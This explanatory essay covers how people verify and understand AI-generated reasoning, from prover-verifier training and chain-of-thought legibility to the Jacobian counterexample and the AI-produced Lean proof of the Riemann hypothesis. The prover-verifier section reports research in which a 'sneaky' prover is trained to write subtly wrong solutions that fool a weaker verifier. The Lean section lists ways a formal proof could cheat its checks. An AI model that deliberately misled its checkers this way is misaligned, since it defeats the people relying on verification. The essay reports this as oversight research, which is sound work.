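Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan invented this method, and Adi Shamir extended it to prove the theorem IP = PSPACE. The theorem means that a verifier can check the answer to any question that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer would take. For example, going through every line of play in a board game limited to 200 moves might take longer than the age of the universe. But the computer would need little memory, because it could try the lines one at a time, so a prover could convince the verifier which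 player wins.

The theorem shows that people can have very good evidence for a result even if nobody could read a full proof. But the verifier has to be able to question the prover, and the claim has to be exact enough to write as a formula. AI models usually give their answers as ordinary text, and readers have to look for mistakes themselves.

### Training a model to write for a weaker reader

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) adapted the idea of a prover and a verifier to written solutions. The OpenAI team first trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

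To measure this, the team asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no paper or calculator. In one problem, a pink frog weighs 50 pounds, and a blue beetle and a green toad each weigh the same as the frog. A yellow snake weighs 10 pounds more than the frog, and a red bird weighs 20 pounds less than the frog. The question is how much a 20-pound container weighs with one of each animal inside. To confirm the model's answer of 260 pounds, a reader had to check five weights and a sum.

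OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that, over nearly 16,000 judgements, people were slower and made nearly twice as many errors when checking solutions from the model trained only for correctness. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where readers most need to catch mistakes.

The team then tried a different kind of training, in rounds:

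- A verifier, a model trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
- The prover learned to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earned a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.
- In the next round, the team trained a new verifier on these solutions as well, so that the old tricks stopped working.

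The sneaky solutions became more subtle. An early one gave 5 × 9 as 36. A later one worked out how much paint would cover 1,150 square feet if a gallon covers 400. Its steps were sensible, but it gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its answer was four gallons instead of three. A verifier can catch this only by checking the division. Errors like this probably pushed the helpful prover towards solutions whose steps are easy to check.

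By the end of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those the model had written before this training. But the model kept only about half of the improvement in maths it had gained from training for correctness alone. Kirchner's team calls this loss a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model solved about 60 percent of problems correctly, compared with 80 percent after training for correctness alone.

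Solutions written for a small model also became easier for people to check, even though the training used no human judgements of clarity. The quality of the solutions depended on the size of the verifier. When it had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, the prover produced rambling, useless text, and when the two were the same size, the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything.

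The experiment is about the effort of reading. Most adults could check any of these solutions with a few minutes and a pencil, so the 45-second limit created the difficulty. The team tested only whether people could verify an answer, not whether they could use the method on a new problem.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the accuracy lost by training a model to write checkable solutions might be partly avoidable. Their model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it.

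Kim and Lee split these jobs between two models. They trained the solver only to get answers right, then trained the translator to rewrite each solution, without changing the answer, so that a small verifier could check it. Training rewarded the translator for convincing the verifier when the solver was right and penalized it for doing so when the solver was wrong.

The solver answered 57.0 percent of the test problems correctly and the translator 56.9 percent, so translation reduced accuracy very little. A single model that Kim and Lee trained in roughly the old way got only 22.3 percent. That is far below what Kirchner's team achieved, so the comparison probably makes the old method look worse than it is. Kim and Lee found that the translations became shorter and better organised, but they did not test them on people.

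The translator had to keep the solver's answer but not its reasoning, so it could have replaced a strange argument with an ordinary one that reached the same result. This would be a problem for someone who wants to know how the solver found the answer, but not for someone who only wants a correct argument they can understand. The method also depends on the existence of a correct, understandable argument, which grade-school problems always have.

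### How far people can use a longer explanation

Even a clearly written explanation can take a lot of work to use. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured this with rules about invented aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. One rule was roughly that if an alien is calm, or if it is nodding and the weather is sunny, it wants either spices or both vegetables and grains. Participants used such rules to choose a meal, check a suggested meal, or decide whether a change in circumstances would make a difference. Another version used medicines instead of food.

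Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took. Each new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that recurred in the rules, added about six seconds. Repeating a condition in several rules made little difference.

People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the researchers wrote out each combination in full than when they named it and defined it separately. Names and chunks usually make thinking easier, but the participants met each name in only one question, so they couldn't learn it and had to keep looking it up. An AI system that explained a proof with 50 new definitions would slow readers in the same way, and the definitions would help only readers who used them for long enough.

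The longer rules did not clearly make people less accurate, perhaps because Lage's team had told them to put accuracy before speed. But the longest explanations had only ten lines of rules, and the analysis covered only 367 of the 900 people recruited, mainly because many failed the practice questions. However, in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), 1,000 people tried to work out what simple models would predict, and they made more mistakes as the number of operations grew.

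Shorter explanations are not always better for catching errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some people could see how much weight it gave each fact, while others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone.

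People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all the weights of the eight-fact model were the worst, which fits the evidence that people can relate only about four variables at once. But people followed the two-fact model with visible weights no more closely than the eight-fact model with hidden weights, even though they would have made better estimates by accepting the predictions.

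The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom without adjusting for this unusual combination, so its price was much too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. The disadvantage essentially disappeared when they added a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms, and also in an experiment where people made their own estimates before seeing the model. So people can know exactly how a model works and still fail to notice when it is wrong, because noticing requires thinking about what the model leaves out.

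### Reasoning that people struggle to read

Reasoning models write long working notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train these models mainly by rewarding correct final answers, so the notes can become hard to read without lowering the reward.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined 14 models and found that some, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning but then gave coherent final answers. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was noticeably more readable.

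The result for R1 is in dispute. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* ran the same code on a copy of R1 from another hosting service and struggled to reproduce the result, as did one reader who replied. Some of the nonsense may have come from the way the original host ran the model. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), R1 scored above 99 percent for legibility, as did two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. But another AI model gave these scores, and it may rate a text as easy to follow when a person would not.

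People also disagree about what the strange passages are. OpenAI's o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". One participant in the online discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* thinks o3's language drifted because nothing rewarded the model for writing like a person. Another compares such passages to their own private notes, which other people also find hard to read. If the passages are shorthand, people should be able to learn it. Researchers could test this by giving readers a few hundred examples with feedback and seeing whether they got better at predicting what the model would do next.

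There is better evidence that these notes are tiring to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared several kinds of worked reasoning as training material for other models and as reading for people. R1's notes were the best training material, but people rated them the hardest to understand and the most frustrating. People found step-by-step solutions generated by a conventional algorithm the easiest, but these were the least useful for training.

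In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how well notes from 12 models helped much smaller models. They gave the small models longer and longer opening portions of a stronger model's notes, asking them to finish the problem each time. More accurate models tended to write less helpful notes, though the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS 120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked 11th for helpfulness, while Kimi K2 Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first.

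R1 came third, so its notes helped small models even though people dislike reading them. This is a reason for caution about using a small model in place of a human reader, as Kirchner's team did, because a small model doesn't get bored or frustrated by thousands of words of repetition. However, these studies measured different things, and a text that is unpleasant to read can still contain everything a checker needs.

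Readers may not need the notes if they have a good explanation of the result. People rated summaries of R1's notes as easier to understand than the notes themselves and as better reflecting the model's reasoning. The apartment experiments suggest that a better test than these ratings would be to put a mistake in the notes and see whether people who read only the summary could find it.

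## The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced in a post that the Jacobian conjecture was false. The post included a formula that Claude had helped to find, but no explanation of why it worked. Anyone who can multiply fractions could confirm half the claim in a few minutes, and a computer could quickly confirm the rest. Other people worked out why the formula worked over the next five days.

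### Undoing a polynomial map

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One such map turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²), and the polynomial map that turns (x, y) into (x, y − x²) undoes it. Squaring a single number is also a polynomial map, but we cannot undo it because 3 and −3 both become 9.

We can still undo squaring near most numbers. If we know that a number is close to 3 and that its square is 9.0601, the number must be 3.01. This fails only near 0, because 0.01 and −0.01 are both close to 0 and have the same square. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if we can undo a polynomial map near every point, we can undo it everywhere with another polynomial map.

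The Jacobian determinant of a map shows whether we can undo the map near a point. It measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a small region around that point, and if it is zero, the map flattens the region. The conjecture allows complex coordinates, and every non-constant polynomial equals zero for some complex numbers. So if we can undo a polynomial map near every point, its determinant, which is also a polynomial, must be the same non-zero number everywhere.

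The conjecture is usually dated to 1939, but *On the origin of the Jacobian conjecture* (Rodríguez Díaz, 2025) traces it to an 1884 paper by Ludwig Kraus, who thought he had proved it. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* lists later proofs by the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner that also contained subtle errors.

### Checking the formula

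Alpöge's map turns (x, y, z) into three new numbers:

- First: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- Second: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- Third: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the first point, x and y are both 0, so the first output is z, which is −1/4, and the other two outputs are 0.

For the second point, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The outputs are:

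- First: (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- Second: −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- Third: 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The third point has the same z, but its x and y both have flipped signs, so xy is also the same. The first output therefore stays at −1/4, and the others change sign, which leaves them at 0.

The map sends three points to one, so it has no inverse, and it is a counterexample if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. The determinant is −2 everywhere. This is tedious to check by hand, but Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated July 20.

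### Why it looked like a miracle

Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, used a count of conditions and coefficients to show how unlikely such a map seems. The outputs have degree at most 7, so the determinant could have degree up to 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables can have 1,330 terms, and all except the constant must cancel, which gives 1,329 conditions. (An early copy of his blog post gives 1,299.) Tao compared this with the 120 coefficients available in a polynomial of degree 7. The map has three outputs, so 360 is a fairer number, but that is still far too few to expect a solution by luck.

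Many polynomial maps have a constant determinant, including every map that we can undo with another polynomial map. We can build very complicated examples by applying simple ones in sequence. It seemed miraculous that all these terms cancelled in a map that we can't undo. According to Gowers's no-coincidence principle, a coincidence like this should have a reason.

At first, not everyone expected to learn much from the counterexample. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that the Columbia mathematician Andrew Blumberg thought it mostly showed that there are "a lot of polynomials". Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that people could check the result "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

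### Three ways to split a cubic

According to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (van Dobben de Bruyn, 2026), Andy Jiang, who had also used AI, posted a geometric explanation on July 20. Tao rewrote it the next day using as little advanced algebraic geometry as possible.

The idea is to multiply a linear polynomial, as + bt, by a quadratic one, cs² + dst + et². The result is a cubic:

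acs³ + (ad + bc)s²t + (ae + bd)st² + bet³

A typical cubic is the product of three different linear factors. Any of the three can serve as the linear polynomial, with the other two multiplied together to make the quadratic, so the same cubic comes from three different pairs. For example, s²t − t³/4 is t times (s − t/2) times (s + t/2). Its three pairs correspond to Alpöge's three points:

| Alpöge's point | Linear polynomial | Quadratic polynomial |
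|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | t | s² − t²/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 | st + t²/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −s − t/2 | −st + t²/2 |

We also need to be able to undo the multiplication near every pair. We can't yet, because doubling the linear polynomial and halving the quadratic gives the same cubic. Tao therefore allows only pairs for which a²e − abd + b²c = 1. The left-hand side, called the resultant, doubles when we do this, so the condition rules out such rescaling.

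The resultant is also zero exactly when the two polynomials share a root, so the condition keeps their roots apart. If we change the cubic slightly, its three roots move slightly. Because the linear polynomial's root was separate from the other two, we can tell which new root belongs to it and recover both polynomials.

This multiplication is reversible near every allowed pair, although three pairs usually give the same cubic. It is not yet a counterexample, because the conjecture is about maps that accept any list of numbers, but a, b, c, d and e must satisfy an equation. Tao next kept only the cubics whose s²t coefficient, ad + bc, is 1. The lists of five numbers that satisfy both equations form a three-dimensional set, but such a set is usually curved in a way that polynomials in three free coordinates cannot describe.

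This set turns out to be ordinary three-dimensional space. If a is not 0, we can choose b and c freely and solve for the others:

d = (1 − bc)/a and e = (1 + abd − b²c)/a²

If a is 0, the two equations become bc = 1 and b²c = 1, so b and c must both be 1, and we can choose d and e freely. Each value of a therefore leaves two free choices. To describe all the cases at once, we have to avoid dividing by a. We can do this by writing

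b = 1 + ay and c = 1 − (3/2)ay − (1/2)a²z

Both divisions are then exact for all y and z. With a = x, Alpöge's first output is be, the second is 2(ae + bd), and the third is 2ac.

We no longer need to check 1,329 cancellations. Because we can undo the map near every point, its Jacobian determinant is never zero, so it must be constant.

### Points that escape to infinity

When we square numbers, the two numbers with the same square get closer together as that square approaches 0, and they merge at 0, where we can't undo the map. Alpöge's map avoids this problem in an unusual way. For any number r other than 0, it sends these three points to (−r², 0, 0):

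- (0, 0, −r²)
- (1/(2r), −3r, 26r²)
- (−1/(2r), 3r, 26r²)

Setting r to 1/2 gives the points we checked above. With r = 1/100, the second and third points are (50, −0.03, 0.0026) and (−50, 0.03, 0.0026). As r shrinks towards 0, two roots of the cubic come together, but the matching points move ever farther away in opposite directions instead of merging. At r = 0, only the first point is left.

*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) describes the same behaviour using a picture that David Speyer proposed on July 23. Two tangents to a parabola pass through any point outside it, and for the curve underlying Alpöge's map there are usually three. Two of the tangents merge when the point reaches the curve, but the map's construction sends the merged tangents to infinity. The determinant condition allows this because it applies only at finite points.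 Seven months before the counterexample appeared, Rodríguez Díaz had traced Kraus's 1884 mistake to the same problem of controlling behaviour at infinity.

### The step without a reason

Tao could have restricted the cubics in other ways. Up to a change of variables, there are three kinds of restriction, which differ in the perfect cubes they exclude. The coefficient of s²t in the cube (ps + qt)³ is 3p²q, which is zero when p = 0 (counted twice because p is squared) or q = 0 (counted once). The other two kinds exclude either three different cubes or a single cube counted three times.

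Only the kind Tao used produces ordinary three-dimensional space. He could verify by calculation that it does, but did not have a "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

Van Dobben de Bruyn found one, in blog posts and a preprint written between July 22 and 24, and later deduced it from a more general theorem. Suppose that we fix the linear polynomial and consider all the quadratics, counting multiples of the same quadratic as one. These form a plane, and the construction removes two lines from it:

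- the quadratics that share a root with the linear polynomial, for which a²e − abd + b²c = 0
- the quadratics whose product with it has no s²t term, for which ad + bc = 0

When a is 0, both equations reduce to c = 0, so the lines coincide. They differ for every other linear polynomial. The theorem implies that the construction gives ordinary space exactly when the lines coincide for just one linear polynomial, again ignoring multiples. If a restriction excludes three different cubes, the lines never coincide. If it excludes one cube three times, the construction removes the whole plane for one of the linear polynomials.

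### Finding the map by hand

The explanations so far show why the map works, but it is less clear how anyone could have thought of it. Arno van den Essen had studied the conjecture since 1985 and wanted to know whether a person could have found the map without AI. In September, his paper *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) derived essentially the same map with elementary algebra.

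The derivation starts from the fact that if a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, none of its outputs can be a product of simpler polynomials. Applying the inverse first would turn such an output into a single variable, which has no factors. Alpöge's third output is x(2 − 3xy − x²z), which is enough to show that the map has no polynomial inverse. Van den Essen looked for a map whose third output was x + x²y + x³z, which also factors, and made the simplest choice at each step. Requiring a constant determinant then fixed the remaining coefficients one after another. The last had to satisfy 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0, whose only solution is −2/3.

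This does not show that somebody would have found the map without AI, because Van den Essen had Alpöge's formula from the start and chose the third output after looking at it.

Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, tried to explain the form of the map from a few simple conditions. Multiplying x by k, dividing y by k and dividing z by k² only rescales the map's three outputs, by 1/k², 1/k and k. This symmetry and two conditions on how z appears allow only 16 terms in the outputs, exactly those in Alpöge's map. They left the coefficients as an open problem, though Tao's construction produces them and van den Essen's equations determine them.

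The symmetry also makes the original coincidence much less impressive. The determinant can contain only terms that the rescaling leaves unchanged, and a map with these 16 terms allows at most 18 such terms besides the constant. The search therefore involves at most 18 conditions on 16 numbers instead of 1,329 conditions on 360.

### Why the explanation came so quickly

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. The Jacobian counterexample now meets this standard, because someone who remembers the two conditions and the idea of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one can recover Alpöge's formula with a page or two of algebra.

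People have also used the idea to produce new results. Gao, with help from Claude on the proofs, built maps in four and five variables that are not just Alpöge's map with extra variables added. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) uses Alpöge's map to construct counterexamples to a related conjecture. The two-variable case of the Jacobian conjecture is still open.

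The explanation came quickly because a short one existed and specialists already knew the concepts it needed. Mathematicians have worked with resultants and tangent lines since at least the 19th century, but nobody had combined them in this way. The formula was short enough to fit in a social media post, so many people could start looking for an explanation on the same day. Jiang used AI to find the first geometric explanation and Tao used it to confirm calculations, while van Dobben de Bruyn worked without it.

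The explanation of why the map works may have little to do with how Claude found it. Monash Lens noted soon after the announcement that the prompts and the model's output were not public. Claude may have multiplied polynomials as Tao did, or it may have searched through formulas with the right symmetry without any reason to expect that one would work. People could find the explanation either way, because it depends only on the map.

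## The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was far harder to read than his Jacobian counterexample. It consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines in total.

### Counting primes

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow. Near a large number n, roughly one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln n for every whole number from 2 to one billion gives about 50,849,235. There are 50,847,534 primes up to one billion, so the estimate is only 1,701 too high.

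The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error in such estimates grows little faster than the square root of the number we count up to. For one billion, it limits the error to about 26,000. People have already counted the primes that far, but the hypothesis gives the same kind of guarantee for numbers too large for anyone to count to. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls this the best possible control over the error.

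Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …. It has only one smooth extension to all the other complex numbers except 1. As *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) explains, the extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other points have real part 1/2.

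An online database lists more than 103 billion nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, and every one has real part 1/2. But there are infinitely many such zeros, so the kind of exhaustive search that settled chess endings could not have proved the hypothesis.

Alpöge's files also prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to the zeta function. Among other things, the generalized hypothesis limits the error in estimates of how many primes end in each of the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9.

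### What the checks established

Checking a major proof usually takes months, as Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out. This time it took a day, partly because Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions eight days earlier that people should ask about any Lean proof from an AI system. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered them in turn:

1. Does the Lean statement mean what mathematicians mean by it? The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
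2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement? A programmer could cheat by redefining the zeta function as something simpler. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the checker? Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. People ran them on the exported proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

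The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check that also covered the generalized hypothesis. Rubinstein found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption. A second, independently written kernel checked all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems behind the result and found no errors. Rubinstein used an AI agent to run these checks but published the scripts so that anyone could repeat them.

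The checks establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, given the usual axioms. They do not cover anything that Alpöge or others have written in English about how the proof works.

On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres recounts that another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems in the argument. Specialists could follow Masullo's draft page by page, but they had not been able to determine whether it was right by doing so.

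### The Navier–Stokes proof

Two months earlier, OpenAI had published its proof that the velocity of a fluid governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can become infinite in finite time, even if the force pushing the fluid is smooth. According to Gamburd, about 10,000 AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours, as a 166-page text and 616,000 lines of Lean. When Gamburd wrote soon afterwards, nobody had publicly said they had read all of it.

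However, people can explain the main strategy behind results of this kind. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed it by hand for simpler equations, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster took it further with help from AI. Buckmaster explained their version to Tao in a half-hour phone call, and Tao (2026) summarised it in a post on September 8. It works roughly like this:

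1. Start with a smooth flow and add a small ripple, confined to a small region, in which the velocity changes over very short distances.
2. The large flow makes the ripple grow exponentially, while the ripple has almost no effect on the large flow.
3. Shortly before the velocity would become infinite, the ripple takes over. It then acts as the large flow for an even finer ripple.

The builders repeat this infinitely many times in a finite time. Gamburd describes OpenAI's proof as a strategy that a machine assembled from this human programme, so the proof is much less mysterious than its length suggests.

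In October, Alexander Bastounis and two colleagues showed that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. Someone who works through the 166 written pages is therefore not reading the argument that the computer checked, and cannot assume that Lean has confirmed a doubtful step. Torres notes that the Riemann proof does not have this problem because it has no written version, but the problem will arise as people write explanations of it.

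Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result in November, in which the velocity becomes infinite without any outside force. The Lean library for the proof has about 600,000 lines, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Tao says the strategy is to compute an approximate solution that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, and then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. Mathematicians had thought this approach might work.

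### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted two editions of the Riemann proof, a compact rewrite of 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein checked the compact one the next day, and all six kernels he tried accepted it.

An editor can shorten a formal proof a lot without any new mathematical idea. Suppose a proof relies a hundred times, for different expressions, on the fact that the square of a number is never negative. A machine may prove this separately for each expression, and an editor can replace those proofs with one general lemma. The editor can also delete lemmas that the theorem never uses and let Lean's automated tools fill in routine steps.

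Alpöge had expected most of the text to be unnecessary. He first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that he was joking. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which would take about eight years to read at 20 pages a day.

Reading a line of Lean carefully may mean looking up the theorem it uses and working out what has changed. If this takes a minute on average, a person who works eight hours every day gets through 480 lines a day:

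| Lean proof | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann, original | 17 million | 97 years |
| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI | 616,000 | 3.5 years |
| Riemann, readable edition | 300,000 | 625 days |
| Riemann, compact edition | 76,000 | 158 days |

In five days, the time it would take a person to understand the proof fell from more than a working life to less than a typical research project. These times are rough, because a line in the compact edition probably takes longer to understand than a line in the readable one. The readable edition, meant for people, is four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest proof is not necessarily the easiest to understand.

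The original also had to include much that a journal article would leave out. Alpöge's files build directly only on Mathlib, so they have to prove any published theorem they need that Mathlib lacks, whereas an article would cite these theorems in a line or two. An expert who already knows them would have much less to read than the table suggests, while a newcomer would first need to learn much of modern number theory.

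### Ten thousand pages by a hundred people

Human proofs can also be extremely long. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite symmetries, much as primes are of whole numbers. About a hundred mathematicians worked for decades to prove that their list of these groups was complete. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, put the proof at around ten thousand journal pages, which would take 500 days to read at 20 pages a day.

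Probably nobody has read every page of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but each part had at least one author who understood it. The proof's weakness was verification. Experts announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, and mathematicians understood its plan, but one large part was missing until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published it in 2004, in more than 1,200 pages.

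The Riemann proof was verified before people understood it. A hundred readers could split its 17 million lines and finish in about a year, but they would have to work out the purpose of each part themselves, since no author could explain every part to them. Even Alpöge has not mastered all the mathematics. He guided the early work but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

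Dividing a proof among many people does not preserve understanding of it forever. Many of the mathematicians who proved the classification of finite simple groups have died or retired, and some specialists have spent decades rewriting the proof in a more unified form, partly so that younger mathematicians can learn it.

The length of a formal proof can be a misleading guide to whether people can understand the argument. Yu and Jia expect a formal version of the classification to take billions of elementary steps. At their generous reading speed of 1,000 steps an hour, someone working eight hours a day would need more than 300 years to read a billion steps. Yet people wrote the original proof, and specialists understand it.

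People can usually summarise a long human proof as a hierarchy of lemmas and main ideas. Yu and Jia suspected that AI-generated proofs might have so little structure that any attempt to shorten them would break them. The Riemann proof is strong evidence against this as a general rule, because it became more than 200 times shorter and still passed every check. But nobody has yet summarised its 76,000 lines as a short list of ideas, which would better test whether people can understand it.

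### What people can say about the argument

Experts have so far described the Riemann proof only in outline. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, said it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of the Langlands program, a set of theorems and conjectures that connect questions about whole numbers to highly symmetric functions called automorphic forms.

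Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who found an elementary way to prove many cases of a simpler, related hypothesis. That hypothesis limits how many solutions an equation over a finite number system can have.

Stepanov's trick is to find a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, so there are at most 1,000 solutions. But roots can repeat, as in (x − 3)¹⁰, which has the root 3 ten times. If every solution is a root ten times, there are at most 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 solutions. The more often the roots repeat, the lower the limit. Mathematicians call the number of repetitions the multiplicity, and they can test for it by differentiating, because a repeated root of a polynomial is also a root of its derivative.

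The Riemann hypothesis is about whole numbers, which can't be differentiated in the usual sense, so the proof needs a substitute for multiplicity. In the note that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge credits Claude with the surprising suggestion to use a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one automorphic form into another. Each link acts as extra multiplicity. For a sum over numbers up to X, the chain has about √X links, so a sum up to one million would need about 1,000.

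Rubinstein wrote a guide to the proof with help from several AI models. The second draft, dated November 22, has 265 pages. The guide starts instead from sums over prime powers. The simplest such sum adds ln p for every power of a prime p up to X. Up to 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, so the sum is 3 ln 2 + 2 ln 3 + ln 5 + ln 7, or about 7.8. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that this sum always stays very close to X.

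The guide's main inequality is an upper bound on a more elaborate sum over prime powers. Rubinstein shows that the Riemann hypothesis follows from this inequality and two further estimates, and he proves the estimates for suitable cases using published theorems. He reduces the inequality itself to 13 numbered hypotheses in the language of classical number theory but does not completely prove any of them in the guide, which leaves the inequality unproved.

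A reader can therefore see how the Riemann hypothesis would follow from 13 technical statements, but not yet why those statements hold. Someone also has to match each statement to a theorem in the Lean files. Otherwise the guide might describe a slightly different argument from the one the computer checked, as happened with the Navier–Stokes proof.

### Five stages

Tao anticipated much of this situation in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), published three months before the Riemann proof. He divides solving a problem into five stages. The third column below shows how they applied to the Riemann proof at the beginning of December.

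| Stage | What it involves | The Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | finding a proof | finished on November 16 |
| Verification | establishing that it is correct | certified on November 21 |
| Communication | explaining it clearly | partial drafts, such as Rubinstein's |
| Digestion | other mathematicians absorb it, accept it and use it | just beginning |
| Canonicalization | the result enters textbooks in its best form | not started |

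Machines have sped up the first two stages far more than the others. Tao expects proofs to pile up between the stages, and calls this "proof indigestion". He also thinks nobody can force the last two stages, because they depend on the judgement of a whole community.

OpenAI's release of 377 results on October 6 fits this prediction. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that many seemed remarkable, but some experts could barely read the papers. Mihalis Dafermos, a specialist in the mathematics of black holes, could not point to a specific mistake in several papers in his field because they were too vague to check. Chaim Goodman-Strauss found new ideas in a paper about tiles but thought it was needlessly hard to read. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a misplaced minus sign.

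Better writing might not fully solve the problem. Tao argues that a proof can be too polished. When people write up a proof, they tend to leave traces of what they found hard, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apology for a clumsy step. These traces show readers where to slow down. If an AI system presents routine and difficult steps equally smoothly, the text may be easy to read but hard to learn from.

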